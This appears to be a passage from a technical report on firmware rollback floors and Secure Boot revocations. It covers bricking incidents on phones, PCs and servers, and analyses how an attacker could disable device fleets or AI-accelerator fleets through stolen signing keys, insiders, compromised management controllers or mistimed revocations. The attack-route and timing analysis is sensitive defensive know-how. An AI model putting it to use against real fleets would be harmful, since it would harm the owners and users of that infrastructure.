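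### Who lost a phone, and who decided

No public count of disabled phones exists for any of these cases. XDA Developers wrote that "many people" had bricked Xiaomi phones, Android Police described a single Pixel 6, and Android Authority referred to "some users" of OnePlus phones. These reports don't give enough information to estimate how many phones failed or what share of each fleet they made up.

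Most of the known victims had deliberately installed older or modified software. This is expected under the boot rule, since official updates rarely install anything below the floor. These users may be overrepresented, because the reports come largely from forums and news sites for people who modify their phones. Someone who took a dead phone to a repair shop might never learn that anti-rollback was the cause. Even so, a fault that disabled many unmodified phones would have been hard to miss.

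Xiaomi, Google and OnePlus each decided alone when to raise the floor. Google explained its reason and published warnings, while Xiaomi and OnePlus explained the change only after users had installed it. None of them offered the new software with the old floor, so owners who wanted to be able to downgrade had to refuse the update and its security fixes. Xiaomi also suggested unlocking the phone and installing different software before the update arrived, but this was too late for owners who had already updated without a warning.

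## Secure Boot revocations that left PCs and servers unbootable

PCs have been easier to rescue than phones. UEFI firmware keeps its revocation list (dbx) in rewritable memory instead of fuses, so someone at the keyboard can usually turn off Secure Boot or restore the original list. But revocations have gone wrong on PCs several times since 2020, and one company, Microsoft, signs updates to the list for PCs from many manufacturers.

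### Who can change the lists

A certificate is a public key packaged with its owner's name and an expiry date. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals what happens to Windows 11 PCs* (2026), the platform key belongs to the PC's manufacturer and controls who can change the key exchange keys. The key exchange keys authorise changes to the allowed list (db) and the revocation list. The revocation list takes precedence, so the firmware refuses to run a revoked program even if the allowed list would accept it.

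Microsoft signs updates to Secure Boot's lists of allowed and forbidden programs with the private key for one of its 2011 certificates. Manufacturers install that certificate as a key exchange key, so Microsoft can forbid a program on PCs that other companies built. Windows delivers the update, but the firmware checks the signature and stores the new entry.

Many Linux systems start through shim, a small program that Microsoft signs. Shim then uses the Linux supplier's own key to check GRUB, the program that loads Linux. Each supplier builds its own GRUB, so blocking one flaw through the revocation list could require a separate entry for every affected build.

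Under Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), developers instead give each boot program a generation number and raise it by one when they fix a serious flaw. The PC stores a minimum for each program, which works like a rollback floor. A reader's comment on OSnews, a site about operating systems, lists the minimums that Microsoft distributed in August 2024: 4 for shim, 3 for GRUB and 4 for Debian's version of GRUB. A copy of Debian's GRUB has to meet both the general GRUB minimum and the Debian one.

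Shim, not the firmware, makes these comparisons, and it also checks itself. A wrong SBAT setting can therefore stop Linux from booting on a PC that still boots Windows.

### KB4524244, February 2020

On 11 February 2020, Microsoft released a Windows update, KB4524244, to block old copies of Kaspersky Rescue Disk, a free tool for cleaning an infected PC whose operating system won't load. A flaw in those copies let an attacker start untrusted software despite Secure Boot. According to Kaspersky's *FAQ*, the flaw became public in April 2019 and the company fixed it that August. TechRadar's *Kaspersky denies it’s responsible for Windows 10 update fails* reports that the update revoked the signatures of the earlier versions.

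Microsoft's *Security update for Windows 10* (2020) lists two known problems: Windows' "Reset this PC" feature could fail, and a "sub-set" of devices had trouble during or after installation. Microsoft did not say how many devices were affected or describe the second problem further. Owners of some HP notebooks reported that the installation froze near the end and that the PC then hung at its firmware screen. At least one owner revived the machine by disconnecting the small battery that preserves its firmware settings.

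The update was for Windows 10 versions 1607 to 1909 and for Windows Server 2016 and 2019. Microsoft also withdrew KB4502496, which SecurityWeek describes as the equivalent update for some older systems, including Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012. Microsoft told affected users to uninstall the update and restart, which did not help those whose PCs could not start Windows. Uninstalling the update also probably left any new entries in the revocation list, because removing a Windows package does not rewrite the firmware's memory.

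Kaspersky denied that its software had caused the failures. On the HP notebooks, a more likely cause was Sure Start, an HP security feature that protects the Secure Boot keys from unauthorised changes. Some owners reported that turning off its key protection solved the problem, but others said their PCs still froze.

HP confirmed a similar fault in November 2023, warning that any of its products made between 2017 and 2023 with Sure Start could hang or loop at a Secure Boot error after certain Microsoft updates. HP listed more than 150 models but said the fault appeared intermittently, on a small subset of devices. It also said the fault was not Microsoft's, and issued new firmware. Users recovered a PC by disabling Secure Boot and Sure Start's key protection, entering a PIN at the next restart to confirm the change, and having Windows reinstall the revocation list.

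Even a valid change that the firmware accepts can lock an owner out. BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, can unlock the disk automatically while the PC's startup configuration stays as expected. Changing the Secure Boot lists can alter that configuration, and BitLocker then asks for a recovery key. Microsoft warned that some manufacturers' firmware might not allow a later update to the revocation list, and described conditions that could trigger BitLocker recovery. Microsoft Support cannot retrieve or recreate a lost key, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10, version 22H2 known issues and notifications* (2025). An owner without the key could recover the PC but not the data on it.

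After the June 2025 Windows update, some first-generation Surface Hubs, Microsoft's large touchscreen computers for meeting rooms, displayed "Secure Boot Violation" and did not start. Microsoft released a replacement update six days later to protect the remaining Hubs, but on 17 June it was still preparing recovery steps for those that had failed. In the meantime, owners could use the Hub as a screen for another computer. Microsoft did not name the cause, so this may not have been a revocation.

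### BootHole, July 2020

BootHole was a flaw in GRUB that became public in July 2020. An attacker with administrator rights or physical access could alter GRUB's configuration file and run malware before the operating system started. According to Dell's *Additional Information Regarding the "BootHole" (GRUB) Vulnerability*, PCs that ran only Windows were exposed too, because their firmware trusted a certificate that covered the vulnerable versions of GRUB. An attacker could therefore add one of those versions to a PC that didn't already have GRUB.

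In response, Linux suppliers issued repaired boot programs, and Microsoft issued a signed update that added the vulnerable ones to the revocation list.

The repaired programs caused the more serious failures. After administrators installed them, some servers running Red Hat Enterprise Linux, or its free counterpart CentOS, did not start. The new programs were faulty, so these servers would have failed even without a revocation. Administrators had to start each server from rescue media and reinstall the earlier versions. If a server had already received the revocation and had Secure Boot on, reinstalling them would not have been enough, because the firmware would have blocked the earlier versions too.

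The revocation had a more limited effect. It stopped existing Linux installation and recovery media from starting while Secure Boot was on, which was unavoidable because those discs and drives contained the vulnerable GRUB. Under Dell's instructions for undoing it, the owner turns on a custom mode for Secure Boot keys in the firmware menu, saves and restarts, then turns the mode off and restarts again. This restores the PC's factory revocation list. The old media then work again, but so do an attacker's copy of the vulnerable GRUB and anything else Microsoft has revoked since the PC was made.

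### The SBAT update of August 2024

Microsoft's August 2024 Windows updates raised the minimum SBAT generations to block old Linux boot programs, including versions of GRUB with a two-year-old flaw. BornCity's *Microsoft responds to Linux boot bricked by Windows August 2024 update* quotes Microsoft's assurance that the change would not apply to PCs that dual-boot Windows and Linux, and reports that such PCs were affected anyway. Owners who tried to boot Linux saw the message "Something has gone seriously wrong: SBAT self-check failed".

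Microsoft confirmed the problem in its notes on the update. According to Neowin's *Microsoft confirms August Patch Tuesday updates break dual-boot*, the company explained that Windows had failed to recognise some customised dual-boot setups, so it treated those PCs as if they had only Windows and applied the new minimums. If the update had required evidence that Linux was absent, it would have missed some PCs that needed protection but done less damage.

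Thurrott's *Microsoft's August Security Updates May Prevent Linux to Boot on Dual-Boot Devices* reports that the problem could affect every version from Windows 10 22H2 to the latest Windows 11, and Windows Server 2012 and later. Microsoft later found very limited or no impact on at least one of these versions, Windows 11 21H2. Neither finding establishes how many PCs lost access to Linux.

Many news stories blamed GRUB, but the words "self-check" point to shim. According to the comment on OSnews, shim reached generation 4 with version 15.8, released in late 2023. On a PC with an older copy, the failure would happen like this:

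1. The firmware accepts shim, because Microsoft's signature is valid and shim is not on the revocation list.
2. Shim reads the new minimum, 4, and compares it with its own generation, 3.
3. Shim stops before it loads GRUB.

Windows doesn't use shim, so it continued to start. BornCity reports failures even on current Linux distributions, though some OSnews readers argued that only neglected installations could have failed, since the fixes had been available for some time. Both accounts may be partly right if updating a Linux system doesn't always replace the copy of the boot program that the PC starts, a possibility one OSnews reader raised.

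The quickest repair was to turn off Secure Boot. Owners could also delete the SBAT setting and keep Secure Boot on, although OSnews noted that this would leave the PC open to the flaw Microsoft was trying to block. For a lasting repair, owners had to boot Linux using one of these methods and install a version of shim that met the new minimum.

### Microsoft's staged response to BlackLotus

Microsoft moved much more slowly with a revocation that could stop Windows itself from starting. BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that starts before the operating system. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Secure Boot Bug* describes it as the first known real-world malware able to bypass Secure Boot. The flaw, CVE-2023-24932, concerns the Windows Boot Manager, the program the firmware starts to load Windows. Attackers can install an old copy that is flawed but properly signed.

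Microsoft released its first fix in May 2023 and left it off by default. It initially tried to list the vulnerable boot managers individually, but in April 2024 it switched to revoking Windows Production PCA 2011, the certificate that signed all the earlier boot managers. SochiOgbuanya (2024), writing for Microsoft, explained that the company was already replacing this certificate because it was close to expiry, which gave it the chance to block every older boot component at once.

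Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) sets out four changes:

1. Windows adds a new certificate, Windows UEFI CA 2023, to the firmware's allowed list.
2. It installs a new Boot Manager signed under that certificate.
3. It adds the 2011 certificate to the revocation list.
4. It raises a version floor for the Boot Manager, which Microsoft calls the Secure Version Number.

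The order determines whether the PC has a program it can start at each point.

| Changes completed | Boot Manager signed under the 2011 certificate | Boot Manager signed under the 2023 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starts | Refused |
| 1 | Starts | Starts |
| 1 and 2 | Starts, but only from other media | Starts, and is now on the PC's disk |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Refused | Starts |
| All four | Refused | Starts if its version meets the floor |

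If Windows made the third change first, the firmware would reject the only Boot Manager on the disk. If it made the second change first, the firmware would not yet trust the new Boot Manager's signature. Either way, the PC would not start with Secure Boot on. Microsoft has interlocked the steps so that Windows will not apply them out of order.

The version floor comes last because the new Boot Manager enforces it. When the Boot Manager starts, it compares its version with the floor stored in the firmware and stops if its version is lower. Older copies don't make this comparison, so if they weren't already revoked, an attacker could use one to avoid the floor. Microsoft plans to raise the floor whenever it fixes a significant security flaw in the Boot Manager, and to deliver the new floor and Boot Manager in the same monthly update.

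### Old recovery media

The third change also disables recovery drives, installation discs and network-boot servers that still use the old Boot Manager. An owner might not discover this until months later, when the PC breaks for an unrelated reason and the recovery drive won't start. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to rebuild their media before they revoke the old certificate. They will have to rebuild it again each time the version floor rises. If a PC has several copies of Windows, the owner should update all of them before revoking the certificate.

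Resetting the firmware's Secure Boot settings to factory defaults removes the 2011 certificate from the revocation list, so an old recovery drive works again. But on many older PCs it also removes the 2023 certificate from the allowed list, and the firmware then won't load the new Boot Manager on the disk. Microsoft supplies a small repair program that the owner can put on a USB drive to restore the missing certificate.

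If a PC fails to start after the changes, Microsoft's recovery procedure is to turn off Secure Boot and reset its keys in the firmware menu, then try to start Windows. If Windows starts, the owner rebuilds its boot files. If not, they reinstall it from existing recovery media. In both cases, they then turn Secure Boot back on. Microsoft warns that the revocation cannot be undone while the device still uses Secure Boot, and that reformatting the disk doesn't remove it.

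### Firmware that cannot take the changes

The firmware manages the lists, so Windows relies on code from many manufacturers to update them correctly. In guidance last revised in June 2026, Microsoft names several systems where these updates do not work or need a fix first.

| System | Effect |
|---|---|
| HP PCs with Sure Start | Windows withholds the changes until the owner installs HP's latest firmware |
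| Arm PCs with Qualcomm firmware | Windows withholds the changes until the manufacturer supplies a fix |
| Macs with Apple's T2 security chip | Only macOS updates can change the lists |
| VMware virtual machines on x86 processors, with Secure Boot on | The virtual machine does not start after the changes |
| Windows Server 2012 and 2012 R2 with a TPM 2.0 security chip | Windows withholds the new Boot Manager and the revocation |
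| PCs with Symantec Endpoint Encryption | The owner cannot apply the changes |

Only the VMware entry describes a machine that stops working. The other systems still start but remain exposed to BlackLotus. The VMware fault could be the most serious for a server operator because one physical server often runs many virtual machines.

Microsoft recommends that organisations test the changes on one device of each type before deploying them widely. If a device's firmware cannot store the new entries and its manufacturer no longer supports it, Microsoft advises upgrading the device.

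These difficulties help explain why the revocation was still optional more than three years after the first fix. In the planned enforcement phase, Windows updates will revoke the 2011 certificate automatically on capable devices, with no way to opt out. Microsoft's guidance in late August 2026 gave no date for this phase, but the company has promised at least six months' notice, which would put enforcement at the end of February 2027 at the earliest.

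### The June 2026 revocations

Meanwhile, Microsoft has continued to revoke individual programs. In June 2026 it began blocking several vulnerable versions of shim (CVE-2026-8863). CyberInsider reports that Martin Smolar, a researcher at the security company ESET, discovered the problem. Developers had fixed the underlying flaws in the main version of shim years earlier, but some suppliers kept shipping customised copies based on old releases, and Microsoft's signature on those copies remained valid.

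These copies of shim also predated SBAT, so they did not check the minimum generation and raising it had no effect on them. Microsoft had to add them to the firmware's own revocation list instead.

The affected products include version 7.2 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, CentOS and Oracle Linux, as well as the disk-erasing tool WipeDrive and diagnostic software from PC-Doctor. A company that uses such a tool only when a PC is already in trouble might not discover until then that the tool no longer starts. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recommends updating the boot programs before installing the new revocation list.

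A PC can be at risk even if none of these products is installed. The motherboard maker GIGABYTE found no vulnerable shim in its firmware, but warned that an attacker could start one from a USB drive on any PC without the updated list.

### Why the expiry of the 2011 certificates did not stop PCs

Microsoft's 2011 certificates also expired in 2026. *CVE-2026-21265 Secure Boot Certificate Expiration Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* reproduces the dates from Microsoft's security notice, and Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* confirms the October date.

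| 2011 certificate | What it signs | Expiry in 2026 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Changes to the allowed and revocation lists | 24 June | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA | Other companies' boot programs and the start-up code on add-in cards | 27 June | Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2023 for boot programs, and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for cards |
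| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | The Windows Boot Manager | 19 October | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Revoking a certificate makes the firmware refuse programs it previously accepted. A certificate that has only expired stays on the allowed list, so the firmware still accepts programs Microsoft signed with it earlier. Microsoft can no longer use it to sign new ones.

A PC without the replacement certificates therefore still starts normally, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) describes it as being in a "degraded security state", in which it gets no new fixes for the early part of startup. Notebookcheck adds that ordinary Windows updates still arrive, but updates to the Boot Manager and the revocation list do not. A faulty new revocation won't reach such a PC, but the PC will also accept any boot program that Microsoft later finds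 to be vulnerable.

Reports published after the last expiry date match this forecast. Maldonado (2026) wrote in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* on 24 October that PCs without the new certificates still started, and Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates* (2026) reported the same a week later. Both are short news items without measurements, but a mass failure would have been hard to overlook.

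In March 2026, a customer asked for a tool to revoke all the 2011 certificates across an organisation. Jason Sandys, answering for Microsoft (2026), replied that the company had no such plans, because existing components still depended on the certificates and revoking them would "completely break Windows". The exception was the Windows Production PCA, the certificate involved in the BlackLotus response, which he said Microsoft recommended revoking in the long run.

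The new certificates have had installation problems too. Most home PCs receive them automatically through Windows Update, but Microsoft's *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026* (2026) tells administrators to manage the process manually on servers that did not come with them. In May 2026, HP confirmed that faulty firmware updates had trapped some business PCs in a loop. According to Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026), the PCs required the BitLocker recovery key at every restart, even after the owner had entered it correctly. The same fault could prevent the 2023 certificates from installing. This delayed the step that has to come before a safe revocation, although the fault itself was neither an expiry nor a revocation.

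### Network adapters and other add-in cards

With Secure Boot on, a server's firmware also checks code from outside the server's own disk. Many add-in cards carry a small program, called an option ROM or expansion ROM, that lets the firmware use the card before the operating system loads. The firmware runs this program only if it trusts the signature. A network adapter needs an option ROM for the server to boot from an image elsewhere on the network.

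NVIDIA has changed that signature on its ConnectX and BlueField network adapters. The ConnectX-8 switched to the 2023 certificate in firmware version 40.47.1026, according to NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*. Under Secure Boot, the server's firmware will not load the adapter's start-up code unless "Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023" is on the server's allowed list.

An administrator who updates the adapter first can therefore cause a failure without revoking anything. A server that starts from a local disk might seem unaffected, since the operating system can load its own driver for the adapter later. A server with no local system disk could fail to start. The simplest repair is to add the missing certificate to the server's allowed list. Going back to older adapter firmware may also work, but NVIDIA does not support downgrading a ConnectX-8 below version 40.45.1020.

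## What an attacker would need to disable a fleet

The PC failures were accidents, and the companies that caused them helped repair the damage. An attacker could make the same kinds of change deliberately to disable a fleet. Under the boot rule, the attacker would have to leave each device with no image that meets both conditions.

To disable a fleet through revocation, an attacker needs a revocation or a higher floor that the devices accept as genuine, which normally requires the signer's signature. The attacker also needs a way to put the change on many devices before the first failures alert anyone. Four routes provide different parts of what the attacker needs.

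| Route | Authority | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen signing key | The thief can sign new changes | The thief still needs a way in |
| An insider or a coerced signer | The signer approves the change with the real key | The signer's normal updates carry it |
| Control of the management controllers | None, unless the attacker also has a signed change | The attacker can reach the servers directly |
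| A genuine revocation sent too early | The signer has already signed it | The attacker still needs a way in, or a way to delay other updates |

### A stolen signing key

In a design such as Caliptra, a thief who can sign firmware with any version number can also raise the minimum version that the chips accept. The thief's ability to revoke the fleet's other keys with the stolen key depends on the chip. If firmware signed with any accepted key can order a revocation, the thief has as much power over the fuses as the legitimate signer, and the outcome may depend on who acts first.

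An attacker who steals the signing key still has to deliver the revocation to the devices, which means breaking into the signer's update service, the owner's network or the devices themselves. That gives defenders another chance to notice.

The Update Framework (TUF), a published design for secure software updates, limits the damage from stolen keys by giving different keys different jobs. An automated server holds a key that signs frequent timestamps, and a thief who takes that key gains little. The root keys, which are used to establish which other keys are trusted, stay offline, and updating them can require several signatures. If attackers obtain enough root keys, the specification advises assuming that they have taken over the affected machines, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

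If a chip trusts one firmware key for everything, the key that signs a routine bug fix can also sign a release that raises the floor to its limit.

### An insider or a coerced signer

An employee who can approve releases doesn't have to steal or forge anything, because the harmful change gets a real signature and is sent out through the usual release process. The employee might have a grievance or be facing blackmail, or a government might order the whole company to sign.

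*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists "well-placed or extorted insiders" as one way states could secretly sabotage a rival's AI project, and gives tampering with model weights, training data and chip factories as examples. Someone who signs firmware for AI chips would be an obvious addition.

Requiring several people to sign each release helps against one dishonest employee, but much less against an order to their employer. Testing each release on a few devices first would catch one that disables those devices immediately. It might miss a release that raises the minimum firmware version a device will accept, which may cause no visible harm until a device needs its older firmware, as on the Pixel 6.

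### Control of the management controllers

Operators use a server's management controller to restart the machine, change its settings and replace its firmware remotely. An intruder who takes over the controllers can therefore deliver firmware images to every server those controllers manage, but still has no signing key. On a server chip built around Caliptra, for example, the boot ROM would check the signature on any image before burning a fuse.

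In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets anyone who can reach a vulnerable controller's management interface skip the login and gain full administrative control. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management-controller flaw listed there. CISA's notice does not identify the attackers or victims, or describe any damage.

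SecurityWeek reports that AMI's controllers are in millions of devices from manufacturers including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia. Not all of AMI's products have this flaw. Eclypsium had confirmed it on servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. AMI released patches, but each manufacturer had to pass them on, so when an operator could fix a server depended partly on who had built it.

An intruder with this access can do serious damage without revoking anything. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, says he could corrupt the firmware, damage components with excessive voltage, or restart the server endlessly. It says he could also spread from one controller to others on the same management network and trap thousands of servers in restart loops that staff can stop only on site. Eclypsium presents this as a possibility, not as something that has happened. But the controllers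 do have these powers, because operators need most of them for ordinary maintenance.

A backup data centre may not help against a bad revocation, because data centres on different continents can belong to one fleet. Eclypsium gave a similar warning about earlier flaws in AMI's software, which it said a cloud provider's fallback sites in other regions could share.

### A genuine revocation that arrives too early

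A valid signature proves that the signer approved a revocation, but not that a particular device is ready for it. Revoking an old key bricks only the servers that have not yet received firmware signed with a new one.

An attacker could disable the servers without forging a signature. He could deliver the revocation early, before the servers receive the preparatory update. He could also hold back that update, so that the operator disables the servers by issuing the revocation on schedule.

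The Update Framework (TUF) defends against related attacks on ordinary software. In a freeze attack, someone keeps a device from learning about new updates. TUF puts an expiry date on its signed index files, so the updater can tell when it has received nothing recent. In a mix-and-match attack, someone combines files that the maintainers never published together. TUF counters this with a signed list of the versions that belong together. A chip that checks only the signature on a revocation has neither protection.

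Microsoft's SBAT update of August 2024 caused a version of this failure by accident. In Microsoft's response to BlackLotus, Windows enforces the safe order of changes, while the firmware checks only that each change has a valid signature. This arrangement therefore protects owners better against mistakes than against an intruder who already controls Windows.

An attacker taking this route can use only what the signer has already signed, and only on devices that are not yet ready for it. A signer that revokes one key normally keeps another in use, so devices bricked this way should be recoverable.

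### The fast-forward attack

An attacker can also block updates by exploiting the protection against installing old software. An updater that follows TUF remembers the version numbers of the index files it last accepted and refuses lower ones. In what TUF calls a fast-forward attack, someone who has compromised the update service raises those numbers far beyond their current values, so the updater then refuses legitimate new index files because their numbers are lower.

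Suppose the legitimate index is at version 57 and the attacker publishes version 1,000,000. The updaters accept it and record the number. When the maintainers regain control and publish version 58, the updaters reject it as an attempt to return to old software. The maintainers could publish version 1,000,001 instead, unless the attacker had already used the highest number the format allows.

The Update Framework has a way to recover:

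1. The maintainers use their offline root keys to sign a new root file, which replaces the keys for the compromised index files.
2. The updater checks that the new root file has enough signatures from both the old and the new sets of root keys.
3. Because the keys for the index files have changed, the updater deletes its stored copies of the timestamp and snapshot files, and the inflated numbers go with them.
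4. It downloads version 58, signed with the new keys, and has no higher number to compare it with.

An attacker cannot make the root file's own number jump in this way, because the updater accepts only a root file numbered exactly one higher than the last.

A chip with a fused counter cannot carry out the third step because it has no stored file to delete, and replacing the signing key does not change the number of burned bits. After a breach, the signer has to work from the minimum version the attacker set, even if the attacker has used up the counter.

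The immediate effect can also be worse for a chip. A computer whose updater rejects new software can keep running its current software, but a chip that rejects all its stored firmware does not start.

### The Viasat modems, February 2022

Attackers have already disabled large fleets by simpler means. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connection.

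According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device for remote access, and reached the network staff used to manage the modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting important data in their flash memory. Large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes.

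*Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, cites an EU Agency for Cybersecurity estimate that the attack affected at least 27,000 devices. The attack also affected 5,800 wind turbines in Germany for several weeks.

Viasat said a factory reset would fully restore the disabled modems, and some customers received a repair over the air. For others, the company thought sending new modems would be quicker, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 to distributors. Replacing recoverable hardware can be more practical than repairing it when someone would have to handle every device.

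Viasat's staff also had to deal with further attacks on the network, which continued for many weeks. DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT* summarises a later talk in which the company described malware on the modems, which the attackers may have delivered through the modems' management commands. An operator reviving a fleet after a malicious revocation might face similar interference, and would have to secure its update system before it could trust the repair.

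### The routers, October 2023

Between 25 and 27 October 2023, hundreds of thousands of home and small-office routers used by one US internet provider's customers stopped working. Black Lotus Labs (2024), the threat research team at the telecoms company Lumen, found that 49% of the modems on the provider's network disappeared from public scans. Customers reported a steady red light, and support staff told them they needed a new unit.

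Press reports, including TechRadar's *This malware botnet bricked over 600,000 routers in coordinated attack*, put the number of disabled routers at 600,000. In June 2024, Black Lotus Labs updated its account, which now refers only to "hundreds of thousands". Black Lotus Labs says the attack mainly affected ActionTec routers, and it suspects that other models disappeared from the scans because the provider was trying to contain the attack. In the scans, the number of internet addresses with ActionTec equipment fell by about 179,000.

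Black Lotus Labs concluded with high confidence that someone had deliberately sent the routers malicious firmware. It traced the infection to Chalubo, malware known since 2018 that gives an attacker remote control of a device. One of the files in the infection chain appeared to date from 25 October, the day the failures began. The researchers did not recover the program that destroyed the routers and could not identify the attacker or explain how the attacker first got in.

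They also argued that a manufacturer's faulty update would normally have affected the same models at other providers. The provider itself could still have sent a faulty update, but the malware and the date of the file make an attack the better explanation.

None of the accounts of the Viasat attack, the router attack or the AMI flaw describes a malicious fuse revocation. Viasat said a factory reset could restore the affected modems, which suggests that no fuses were burned, because a reset cannot restore a burned fuse. Black Lotus Labs thought the router attacker had probably corrupted the firmware.

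The two attacks are better evidence of motive and scale. In each, the attacker was apparently willing to disable tens or hundreds of thousands of devices within days, and the published accounts don't indicate that a stolen signing key was necessary. An attacker who only wants an outage has easier options than fuses, which may be one reason to expect few attacks through them. They would appeal mainly to someone who also wanted to prevent the repair.

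### Why a thief might keep a stolen key secret

A thief who uses a stolen signing key to brick a fleet reveals that something is wrong with the fleet's keys or updates. The signer will investigate, and can revoke the stolen key on any devices that still work. If the thief quietly installs spying software instead, the key may remain useful for years.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this kind of choice for governments that hold secret means of attack. Help Net Security's *Equation determines the optimal moment for a cyber attack* describes the model's two main terms as probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that a means of attack will still be usable in the next period if its owner uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still be usable if its owner waits.

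These definitions lead to a simple comparison. Let *g* be what the attacker gains by acting today, and let *V* be the value of still having a usable key in the next period. Leaving aside any preference for earlier gains, the attacker does better by acting now if:

*g* + *S* × *V* > *P* × *V*, or *g* > (*P* − *S*) × *V*

The following figures are invented to show how much the type of attack matters, with *V* set at 100.

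| Situation | Persistence (*P*) | Stealth (*S*) | Gain needed to act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet spying | 0.95 | 0.90 | More than 5 |
| Bricking the fleet | 0.95 | 0 | More than 95 |
| Bricking the fleet when the signer is about to revoke the key | 0.10 | 0 | More than 10 |

Spying is worthwhile even for a small gain, because the thief will probably keep the key. Open sabotage has to be worth almost as much as everything the key could bring later, but a smaller gain can justify it if the thief expects to lose the key anyway. In The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*, Iliev makes the general point that the less persistent a resource is, the sooner its owner should use it.

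The weeks before a planned revocation could be unusually dangerous. A signer has to announce the change early enough for owners to prepare, but a thief who has the key also learns from the announcement how long it will keep working. If the signer suspects a theft, a long notice period gives slow-moving owners time to prepare but leaves all owners exposed to the thief for longer.

Open sabotage also becomes more attractive in a crisis, when an outage on a particular day is worth more than future access. The attack on Viasat fits this pattern. An ordinary criminal has less to gain from permanently disabling a fleet. He could demand money by threatening to do it, but once he had, he could no longer charge the owner to restore the fleet.

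### Sabotage of AI computing

Some attackers might want the outage for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have reason to disable the AI projects of a state close to overwhelming superiority in AI, because that state would threaten their survival whether or not it kept control of the technology. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

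They describe a series of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spies learn about the rival's project.
2. Saboteurs secretly degrade its training runs or make its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. The state attacks those sites physically.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

This is an argument about what states could do and would have reason to do, not a report of attacks, and it doesn't mention revoking firmware keys. A fleet-wide revocation would probably count as an open attack. AI hardware fails for many ordinary reasons, which can hide a small amount of sabotage, but if thousands of chips rejected their firmware for the same reason, investigators would quickly turn to the keys. The burned fuses would also remain as evidence.

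Permanent damage would appeal to a state that wants to delay a rival, because replacing a large stock of advanced chips could take much longer than reinstalling software. But it is harder to use in a limited confrontation, because the attacker cannot offer to undo the damage in return for concessions, and the victim may respond as it would to physical destruction.

The attacker would also have to confine the damage. Many customers, including hospitals, the attacker's allies and the attacker itself, may use the same model of chip with the same keys. A revocation takes effect only on devices that receive it, so a state could in principle limit it to one operator's management network. If it used the manufacturer's ordinary updates instead, it could disable many systems unrelated to the rival project. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous AI projects from data centres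 that run consumer services, but a state attacking through shared updates could not reliably spare those data centres.

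## What is known about revocation on AI accelerators

Whether a bad revocation could disable AI computing depends on what the chips can revoke. NVIDIA has documented key revocation fuses in the small security chips that guard several parts of its AI servers. Linux source code shows that some older NVIDIA GPUs keep firmware version numbers in fuses. Neither source establishes whether NVIDIA's main AI chips, such as the H100, can themselves revoke a signing key.

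### How Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start

The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation and the B200 to its successor, Blackwell. Each GPU contains a Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives this sequence:

1. The FSP completes its own secure boot.
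2. The driver, the software through which the server's operating system controls the GPU, sends the FSP a message. It contains the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts that firmware.
4. That firmware checks and starts the program that manages the GPU while it works.

The driver supplies the public key in step 2, so the FSP needs some way to distinguish NVIDIA's keys from an intruder's. If it compares the key with a hash stored in fuses, as a phone does, it could also check for revocation then. The kernel documentation doesn't describe how the FSP authenticates a key or mention revocation. It is written for driver developers, who don't need those details, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the FSP checks for revocation.

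Some failures in the sequence look easy to repair. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that NVIDIA typically ships the firmware for steps 3 and 4 with the driver. If the FSP rejected that firmware, the operator could probably recover the GPU by installing another driver.

The FSP's own firmware would be harder to replace. Some boards carry an external root of trust, a separate security chip that checks firmware before it runs. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, report that on these boards both the external chip and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware. The firmware has to pass both checks, so a revocation in either place could stop the GPU.

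### Fused version numbers in the Ampere generation

Ampere, the generation before Hopper, boots in more stages. One of them runs FWSEC, a program stored on the graphics card that checks other firmware after a reset. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, the FWSEC image can carry several signatures, and its header records the version number each one is for.

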